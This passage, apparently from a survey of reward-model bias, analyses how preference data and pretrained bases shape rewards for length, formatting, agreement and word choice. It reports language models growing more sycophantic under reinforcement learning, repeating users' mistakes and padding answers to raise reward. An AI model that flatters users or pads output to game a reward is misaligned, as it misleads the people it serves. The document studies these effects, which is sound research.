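Now take pairs that contain one long and one short response of otherwise equal value, and suppose that annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that adds a fixed amount $w$ for length has the lowest loss at

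$$w = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405.$$

The weight of 0.405 correctly predicts that annotators choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, but because it is greater than zero, it ranks the longer response first in every pair. A single score for each response cannot express the fact that annotators chose the shorter one in the other 40%. A weight of 0.01, which corresponds to a choice rate of 50.25%, would produce the same rankings.

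Picking the best of several answers with a reward model uses only the ranking, so the longer answer wins every time if nothing else differs. In reinforcement learning, the size of the weight matters too. Shapira and colleagues start from the standard result that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If half of the original model's responses are long, the share after training is 60% at $\beta = 1$, the same as the annotators' rate, and 98% at $\beta = 10$.

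Most pairs also differ in other features, and a length weight of 0.405 changes the ranking only if those features favor the shorter response by less than 0.405. If annotators chose the correct answer in 90% of otherwise equal pairs, correctness would have a weight of 2.2 and would easily outweigh length. Yet on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, several reward models gave the incorrect but more elaborate answer the higher score more than half the time. The annotators may have missed many errors, so that correctness only weakly predicted their choices. The network may also have been unable to detect the errors, or training may have given style more weight than the log-odds justify.

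### Length in the early open datasets

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues made the best-known comparison between how much a dataset favours longer responses and the rewards given by models trained on it. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three open datasets. WebGPT contains answers to open-ended questions, labelled by human annotators. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with upvotes deciding which answer counts as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote the chosen response under one instruction and the rejected response under a contrasting one, such as a request to be unhelpful, and nobody compared the two responses.

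To measure the effect of length, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and correlated the rewards with the lengths. Comparing responses to the same prompt keeps the reward's arbitrary zero from affecting the result. They then removed pairs from the training data until, for each size of length difference, the longer response was chosen as often as the shorter one, and repeated the training on this balanced data.

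| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes these results as the amplification of a mild imbalance into a strong correlation, but imbalance and correlation are measured on different scales. In the 60% example, the weight on length is only 0.405, yet the correlation between reward and length is exactly 1 because the reward depends on nothing else. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model has learned little besides length. This probably explains much of the WebGPT result, which combines the smallest imbalance with the largest correlation. The WebGPT model was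 only 6 points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response, and after balancing its accuracy was close to chance.

Singhal and colleagues averaged the reward gap for each training pair over several passes through the data and found that most gaps stayed near zero. When the model was confident, it mostly scored the longer response higher. The great majority of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the chosen response was shorter.

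Reinforcement learning against these reward models made responses longer. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded closeness to a target length. On each dataset, the language model trained with this formula beat the starting model about as often as the one trained with the learned reward did (56% against 58% on WebGPT). Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour longer responses themselves.

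These figures describe small reward models from 2023. In the newer tests by Fein and colleagues, which used different prompts, no reward model had a correlation above 0.17 between score and length among responses to the same prompt.

The RLCD result is the hardest to explain by the frequency of long responses alone, because most of the correlation remained after balancing.

### Features that stand in for something else

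A feature can receive weight even if annotators don't care about it. Suppose they care only about quality and choose the better response 80% of the time. Suppose also that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs. They then choose the longer response in $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of pairs. A reward model that can measure length but not quality gives length a weight of $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$.

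If the model could measure quality perfectly, the best weight on length would be zero, because length would add no information. If it instead has an internal signal that identifies the better response 80% of the time, and the signal's mistakes are unrelated to length, the best weight is 0.37. This is only a quarter lower than the weight with no quality signal, because length still helps in the cases that the signal gets wrong.

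Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When the effects are small, the fitted weight on a feature is approximately

$$b + c\,\delta,$$

where $b$ is the feature's own effect on the log-odds of being chosen, $c$ is the effect of the unmeasured quality, and $\delta$ is the average difference in quality that goes with one unit of difference in the feature. With length as the only input, the example has $b = 0$, $c = 1.39$ and $\delta = 0.4$, so the approximation gives 0.55 against the exact 0.49. The second term can also be negative. If hedged answers in the training data are wrong more often than direct ones, hedging gets a negative weight even from annotators who don't mind it. This may account for part of the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured, though they did not test the idea.

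In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use a causal diagram to show length as a confounder, because it is correlated with the features that express what people want and also affects the learned reward. The correlation may arise because good answers need more words or because annotators tend to prefer longer ones. Shen and colleagues point out that a reward model that relies on this shortcut can do very well on held-out pairs, because length predicts quality there just as it did in training. The shortcut becomes a problem when reinforcement learning produces text that differs from those pairs. A language model can increase its reward by padding its answers, and length then no longer predicts quality in the way that justified the weight on it.

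Rewritten pairs break the same link, which may be one reason the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* scored the longer version higher much more often than people chose it.

This mechanism could also explain the RLCD result. An instruction to be unhelpful probably changes how informative a response is, and balancing by length doesn't remove that difference. If the reward model learns to score informative responses highly, and the more informative of eight responses are usually also longer, scores will correlate with length even if the model gives length itself no weight. Singhal and colleagues suspect instead that training is dominated by a small set of easy pairs in which length correctly predicts the preferred response. They cannot distinguish the two explanations from their measurements, because they never changed a response's length while keeping the rest fixed.

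### Which features predict the annotators' choices

If the statistical account is right, the features that predict human choices should be the ones that earn weight. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for these features in the helpfulness portion of hh-rlhf. Sycophancy is the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken belief. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. Each comparison became a number $\phi_i$ equal to 1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice:

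$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Revel and colleagues used labels of this kind to explain a model's rewards. Here the regression explains the choices in the comparison data, so each $\alpha_i$ estimates how much a feature contributes to the log-odds that a response is chosen when the other 22 features are equal.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data had reached about 72%. The similar accuracy suggests the large model's predictions may contain little beyond these 23 features, but the two models could also be predicting different pairs correctly.

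No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24. The fitting method pulls all weights towards zero, so the true effects may be somewhat larger. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. When the two conflict, the outcome depends on the relative size of their effects and on the other features of the two responses.

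To see how such conflicts turn out, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them. They scored replies with Claude 2's reward model, whose training data included the hh-rlhf comparisons. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, though the preference may owe as much to detail as to agreement. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually strong, since each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

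Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The human log-odds in favour of the truth are therefore smaller on hard questions, and a reward model that reproduced them perfectly would have a smaller gap between its scores.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the response it scored highest, out of up to 32, made a language model less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated the user's mistakes more often and gave more praise to arguments that the user said they liked. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the reward cannot have been the only cause.

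A later analysis suggests that the data plays a smaller and less consistent role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. Many of the largest differences occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A dataset's average preference for agreement can therefore come largely from prompts where the user is right.

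### When bias in the labels becomes bias in the reward

Shapira and colleagues avoid this averaging by working with one prompt at a time. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. A mixed pair contains one response of each kind. Let $y_1$ be a random agreeing response from the original language model and $y_0$ a random correcting one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds with which annotators choose agreement:

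$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

The corresponding quantity for the reward model is the difference between the average rewards of the two groups,

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}[r(x,y_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}[r(x,y_0)].$$

Their theorem states that $\Delta(x)$ is positive exactly when $B(x)$ is positive, assuming unlimited data, an unrestricted reward function and human preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, each mixed pair's reward gap equals its log-odds, so $\Delta(x) = B(x)$. If a reward model then scores agreement highly, the problem is in the labels, which the model has learned correctly.

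The theorem also shows that which type of response gets the higher average reward depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins, not on how often it wins. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat every correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595 = -0.095$, so correcting responses get the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible however often agreement wins. In practice it matters only for mild preferences. To reverse an average win rate of 90% with two such groups, the weaker group would have to win fewer than one comparison in $10^{18}$.

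When human preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, $B(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$ can have opposite signs. The paper gives an example with four responses in which annotators choose $b$ over $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ over $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ over $b$ 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. With $b$ among the agreeing responses and $c$ and $d$ among the corrections, $B(x)$ is 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards give $\Delta(x) = -0.07$. The example is rather extreme, because the three percentages add up to about 257. For any group of annotators with fixed rankings, they would add up to at most 200, since each annotator can agree with at most two of the three preferences.

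A second theorem limits the damage from smaller misfits. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute difference between the actual and the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\Delta(x) \ge B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

For example, annotators might choose agreement in 60% of comparisons for every mixed pair, with $\delta = 0.1$. The theorem then guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement if the average error is below 3.6 percentage points.

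For the empirical test, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a set that Sharma and colleagues had published, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the one given. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. They then scored the responses with three open reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The accuracy-first responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%, a similar rate for all three models.

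They then sampled $N$ responses from a different language model and picked the highest-scoring one. As $N$ increased, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts where the average reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. So the direction of the reward gap predicted the change in behaviour, even though the gap was measured on another model's responses.

The test measured $\Delta(x)$ but not $B(x)$, so it supports the claim that biased rewards produce biased behaviour more directly than the claim that annotators' biased labels produce biased rewards. The agreeing responses may also have been more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the results include prompts from that template, some of the gaps in favour of agreement are justified.

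Annotators might choose an agreeing response because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief it affirms. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes the bias stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They have not tested this, but comparing labels from prompt writers and independent annotators on the same pairs could test it.

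### What the comparisons leave undecided

Even unlimited comparison data determines the reward gaps only for the kinds of response it contains. Suppose every response in the comparisons has between 50 and 400 words, and the log-odds of being preferred rise steadily with length over that range. Beyond 400 words, one reward function might keep rising, another might level off and a third might fall. If they agree up to 400 words, all three have the same loss, but reinforcement learning against the first could produce answers of 2,000 words.

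The feature weight itself can therefore depend on where someone measures it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a reward model's reliance on a set of features $\Phi$ as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to its reward:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r].$$

Like a plain correlation, $g$ depends on which prompts and responses the expectations are taken over. A reward that peaks at 300 words has a positive coefficient for length among shorter answers and a negative one among longer ones. Such a curve might help explain why Fein and colleagues' newer models often gave higher rewards to longer responses but lower rewards to the expanded mathematics solutions.

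The data also does not determine which of several equally predictive features the reward should depend on. If every long response in the training pairs is also a bulleted list and every short one is plain prose, the 60% choice rate fixes only the sum of the two weights, at 0.405. Either feature could have a weight of 0.405 and the other 0, or lists could have a weight of 1 and length a weight of −0.595. Lamparth and colleagues emphasise that this ambiguity does not depend on sample size, so more pairs of the same kind would not help. It can also make a spurious feature indistinguishable from one that people care about. In practice, length and lists do not always coincide, and the pairs in which they differ help separate their weights, but there may be few such pairs.

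Two reward models can predict the same choices about equally well and differ widely in how closely their scores follow length, as an experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows. They added training pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt counted as chosen over a random response to a different prompt. On WebGPT, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, while the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35. On RLCD, accuracy stayed at 80% and the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Because the extra pairs changed the training data, this is not a pure case of two solutions to the same problem. Wang and colleagues, who reduce style bias by reweighting the training pairs, attribute the bias to the combination of the data and the learning process.

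## Words and values, and what the pretrained model contributes

A reward model scores every response, even when the comparisons it was trained on don't determine what the score should be. In those cases, the score depends partly on the language model from which developers built the reward model. One-word answers are useful for studying this dependence because annotators rarely compare them, so preference datasets contain little direct evidence about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom".

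### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and came from the upper part of the RewardBench ranking. Their developers had built them from language models in Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family.

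Christian and colleagues gave each reward model every token in its vocabulary as a one-token response (about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama) and ranked the tokens by reward. The tokens include word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and whitespace. Because the search is exhaustive, researchers don't have to guess in advance which words matter, and it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token response.

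The highest-scoring tokens are mostly words for things people value, such as love, freedom, hope and wonder. The lowest-scoring include slurs, words for murder and sexual violence, and fragments of code. The ranking varies a great deal between models, even two from the same developer. The Gemma-based model, with 2 billion parameters, ranks "LOVE" and "felicity" highest and also gives a high score to "sonder" (the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model, with 3 billion, ranks "freedom" first and has "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top.

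The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores mostly to violence and slurs, and the Llama-based one mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern comes from training for harmlessness and the second from training for helpfulness. But Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so different training objectives are unlikely to explain the difference.

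Some of the small differences between word scores mean little. The 2025 paper cites the Gemma-based model's higher score for "miraculous" than for "miracle" as a sign that its scores depend more on feeling than on grammar, but the two scores differ by only 0.016 on a scale from about −9.6 to 4.6.

To measure the disagreement, Christian and colleagues also had the ten models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two Wikipedia entries they rank higher. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.55, meaning they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. All ten models rank in the upper part of the same public benchmark, so models with good benchmark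 scores can still differ a lot in their preferences on unusual inputs.

The models agreed less with the website's users than with each other. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the users' ranking was 0.29, meaning they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. Some of this gap comes from the set-up, since the users saw pictures, were not a representative sample, and answered a vaguer question than the models did.

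### Good answers, bad answers and the reversed question

In all ten models, most tokens get low rewards and a few get much higher ones, so the scores distinguish more finely among good answers than among bad ones. This is probably partly because most tokens are fragments that wouldn't answer any question. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked at just the words that human experts had rated for sentiment, from −5 to 5. The reward rose with sentiment, and in eight of the ten models it rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones.

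When they then asked for the worst thing ever, negative words got higher rewards than positive ones. The slope was also steeper on average among negative words, although only five models showed this clearly. A word's score therefore depends on how well it answers the question, and is not a fixed value.

Most tokens scored low as answers to both questions, and a few scored high on both, including "sonder" and non-committal answers such as "depends". Christian and colleagues compare the effect of reversing the question to a finding that people attend more to good points when choosing an option and more to bad points when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators only which response is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models insensitive to differences among harmful responses. If so, the effect must come from the annotators' judgement, because the Bradley-Terry loss treats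 "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" as the same label.

There is some evidence that the models are insensitive to differences among the entries people rank lowest. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of EloEverything users among the hundred entries the users ranked highest, and 0.08 among the hundred they ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models placed it considerably higher.

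### Common words

Common words tend to get higher rewards than rare ones. Christian and colleagues related each word's reward to how often it occurs in written and spoken English. They found a significant positive effect of frequency in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing, in eight when it asked for the greatest, and in seven when it asked for the worst. They liken this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure.

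Positive words are also more common in English than negative ones, which could produce the same pattern. When the regression included sentiment, the number of models with a significant effect fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", and rose to eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore explains much of the effect on the two positive questions. However, the word lists cover only part of the vocabulary, and a smaller sample would also make a real effect harder to detect. On the negative question, sentiment had hidden some of the effect, because common words are more often positive and so are poorer answers to that question.

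The authors suspect that information about word likelihood in the pretrained language model affects the reward score. A network that predicts the next token well has to keep track of which words are likely, and the reward head can use that information along with everything else.

Reward models may also learn to favour common words from annotators. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. Reward models would then score common words highly for the same reason as length, because people chose responses that had them. The paper also finds that, in language models that act as judges, post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its preference towards predictable writing. This fits better with a preference that comes from pretraining, but these judges are not reward models, so the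 finding may not carry over.

A more mundane explanation is that common words make better answers. Someone asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word would probably pick a common word, and the regression doesn't measure how apt an answer is. Nobody has yet compared reward models trained on the same pairs before and after the pairs were balanced for word frequency, which would help distinguish between the first two explanations.

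### References to groups of people

Some of the lowest scores go to words for minorities. In the Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters, "homosexuals" scored −11.3, within 0.2 of the lowest score of any token, and a plural noun for Black people scored close to the bottom in the Gemma-based model. EloEverything users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the ten reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The models also ranked entries about sex thousands of places lower than users did.

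Christian and colleagues think that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. They point to hate-speech classifiers, which flag harmless text that contains words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". If this explanation is right, a group's name stands in for hatefulness, because annotators reject hateful attacks on the group and the reward model learns to score the name itself lower. This is plausible, but Christian and colleagues did not check it against the training data.

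A low score here may reflect a penalty for mentioning the group at all, rather than a negative view of the group. In a search over responses of two and three tokens, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which fits such a penalty. A low score is right for the "worst" question, since the answer would be antisemitic. But a penalty that applies whatever the question could do harm if it also lowered the score of, say, a good answer about Jewish history, and we can't tell from single words whether it does.

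### From one word to a full response

A full search over longer responses would take too long, so Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm developed for breaking the safety training of language models. It starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the reward to suggest swaps. This finds a high-scoring string, but not necessarily the best one.

In the search on the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" between two Markdown bold markers scored 9.0, compared with 4.6 for the word alone. That difference is much larger than the 0.7 points between "LOVE" and "miracle", which ranked about twenty places lower. The highest-scoring longer responses were ungrammatical mixtures of compliments, emoji and formatting. Answers that called the question subjective scored well whether it asked for the best or the worst thing.

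So a one-word answer's score is a poor guide to what the model will reward in full responses. A 300-word answer differs from a one-word answer in almost every feature, and replacing "respect" with "love" in the longer answer may hardly change its score. Reinforcement learning also rarely produces anything close to these extreme strings, as long as the penalty for drifting from the starting model is effective. One-word answers are more useful for comparing reward models, because every model scores the same short inputs and researchers don't have to choose a sample of responses.

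### Looking for features inside the network

For longer responses, researchers can look for features in the network's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation vector $h$ from a small selection out of many thousands of fixed directions. Its training minimises

$$\|h - \mathrm{Dec}(f)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1,$$

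where $f$ lists how strongly each direction is present and $\mathrm{Dec}(f)$ is the rebuilt vector. The second term keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. The hope is that each direction will then correspond to one recognisable property of the text.

An early experiment applied the method to a reward model of about 7 billion parameters trained on hh-rlhf. The experimenters trained autoencoders on six of its layers, each with about 32,000 features. They kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the reward, and shortlisted 300 features. They then removed these one at a time, reran the model and recorded how much the reward changed. To check what the most influential features responded to, they wrote short prompts and answers.

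Several of the features were crude. The model penalised web addresses, even the slashes after "https", so strongly that an answer with a made-up address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. It penalised repeated text, heavily if the repetition was exact and slightly if it was paraphrased. It also penalised "I don't know", even when that was the intended answer. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised the reward, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Larger and newer models similarly penalise hedging and reward agreement.

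Removing the responsible features usually closed only part of the gap in reward between two answers. For web addresses, a sizeable gap remained even after the experimenters removed the five most influential features. Either the same property was spread over more features than they had found, or the answers differed in other ways that affected the score. For example, a missing full stop was enough to lower the reward.

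The experimenters also gave reasons for caution. Studying pairs with unusually large gaps is likely to miss features that have smaller effects across many responses. Their test prompts had fewer than 100 tokens, and the autoencoders for the later layers worked badly. Many of the other features looked sensible, such as staying on topic and correct grammar. A phrase like "Thank you. No problem!" may never have appeared in that form in a training response. If so, its high score shows a failure on unfamiliar text rather than how the model scores ordinary answers.

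Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, give better evidence on where such features come from. They studied six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the language model before it became a reward model. To find features for formatting, they had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the markup without changing the words. They picked the ten features that increased most strongly and consistently with the markup, including one that responded to the asterisks around bold text. Setting these features to zero while the reward model scored a response raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the Easy pairs and by 1.0 where the styles matched.

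Most of the candidate features were in layers 1 to 3 of 32, but the search covered only the first ten layers because the autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly above that. Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the upper layers and leaves the lower ones mostly unchanged. That may be right, but later layers can be harder to reconstruct anyway. In the earlier experiment, the later-layer autoencoders did badly even though they had been trained on the reward model itself.

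Removing the ten features found in the Skywork model also affected the other five models, but in very different ways. In URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy on the Hard pairs from 53.7% to 67.9% and left the overall average almost unchanged. In AllenAI's Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and accuracy dropped even on the style-matched pairs. All six models get the same formatting detectors from the language model, but how much each reward depends on them seems to vary with the later training.

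Two AllenAI models in the same tests suggest that the starting model can also affect how much a reward model relies on style. AllenAI built one from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 and the other from Meta's instruction-tuned version. Before any intervention, accuracy dropped by 34.5 points from Easy to Hard in the first and by 46.9 in the second. If the rest of their training was alike, instruction tuning made style easier for the reward model to use.

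Other researchers use the method in training reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places a pretrained autoencoder inside the reward model, so each score comes from a small number of readable features. *SAFER* (2025) finds a reward model's safety-related features and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data.

### Agency in Llama, communion in Gemma

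The contrast between "freedom" and "love" in the two models from one developer could have been a coincidence. In the 2025 data, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' token rankings were, but most of this disappeared once the regression included how close the two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard. Ten models give only 45 pairs, which is too few for the regression to separate the two influences well.

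Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the contrast with word lists from psychology. The Big Two dictionary, which experts compiled and validated for analysing human writing, sorts words into agency and communion. Agency concerns a person's own goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion concerns relationships with others (love, family, friendship). Many entries are stems such as "achiev\*". The researchers wrote out plausible completions by hand because automatic completion turned "win\*" into "winter". They used the 162 nouns on the resulting list and a second dictionary that covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

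The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half of them positive and half negative. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The differences were roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the two families overlap a good deal.

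The contrast is also relative. Of their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five for communion and none for agency, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 for communion and 2.3 for agency. The Llama-based models therefore favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones.

The second dictionary gave a less clear result. On positive questions, words for authority and fairness ranked higher in the Llama family, and words for care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the Gemma family. On negative questions, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, as if each family scored certain words higher whatever the question, so they are hard to interpret as differences in values.

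### The same difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited the contrast, the language models they were built on should already have it. Christian and colleagues looked up the log-probability that the smallest Gemma 2 model and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave each noun as an answer to the same 54 questions. Only 82 of the nouns were single tokens in both vocabularies. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and the pattern again reversed on the negative questions. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the contrast, so it cannot come only from the companies' own preference training.

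They also compared the two instruction-tuned models over every shared token, without a word list. The difference in log-probability can itself serve as a reward, but the raw difference is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

with $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama. "Freedom" came out as the token most characteristic of Llama. The most characteristic of Gemma was the Markdown marker for bold text, followed by "Love". The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" had the same direction in all 21 combinations of three Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and mostly grew with size.

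Because of the weighting, this measure mostly compares each model's top answer, and a larger model that is more confident in its top answer would show a larger gap. The measure is therefore better evidence that the contrast is consistent across model sizes than that it grows with size. The small Gemma-based reward model gave "LOVE" nearly twice the score when the word was in bold. Its preference for formatting may have the same origin as its preference for the word, but no experiment has tested this.

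### Identical data, different starting points

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the same two small instruction-tuned models and trained both with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same pairs and settings. They made two passes through the data with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and searched the full vocabulary with each copy.

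When trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's preference collection, the Gemma-based and Llama-based models already showed the familiar contrast at the first saved copy, after 16,000 pairs. The contrast narrowed over the next few copies as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining between the two models.

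To vary the amount of data, they drew sets of roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The final gap between the two models was smaller with more pairs, and it took about 100,000 or more to mitigate it. The source of the pairs had little effect.

Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. A reward model that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more strongly towards communion than Gemma's. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and it remained after 106,000 pairs of the other collection. The contrast was also striking in the single developer's public Gemma-based and Llama-based models, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their loss included an extra term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. That term may have preserved the inherited preferences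 too, but a different mixture of data could also be responsible.

The controlled runs are the strongest evidence that the base model causes part of the difference, since almost nothing else varied. They are weaker evidence about how durable that difference is. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the runs do not separate the narrowing due to new comparisons from the narrowing due to longer training. LoRA also limits how far the network can move from its starting point, and because the models were small, it is unclear how much data a large one would need.

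### How a starting point survives training

The arithmetic of the reward head explains how identical pairs can produce different scores. Suppose that the backbone is fixed and the head starts at $w_0$. For a pair with reward gap $g_i$, a step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss adds to $w$ a positive multiple of $\sigma(-g_i)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the pair's difference vector. After any number of steps,

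$$w = w_0 + \sum_i c_i\, d_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,$$

and the reward of a new response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$w_0 \cdot h(x,y) + \sum_i c_i\, d_i \cdot h(x,y).$$

A new response scores highly if its representation points the same way as the differences between chosen and rejected responses in training. Both $d_i$ and $h(x,y)$ come from the pretrained network. If "love" lies close to whatever separates kind answers from curt ones in one network, and "freedom" lies close to whatever separates informative answers from vague ones in another, the same comparisons will favour different words, even if neither word occurs in any training pair. (The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each coordinate, which makes it approximate.)

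The pretrained network also determines how large a weight the head needs to use a feature. Take the earlier log-odds of 0.405 for length and 2.2 for correctness. Suppose a difference in length moves the representation by 10 units along its own direction, while a factual error moves it by only 0.5. The head then needs a weight of 0.04 for length and 4.4 for correctness, which is about a hundred times as large. A feature that is already large and easy to read off needs only a small weight, which also affects how soon training picks it up.

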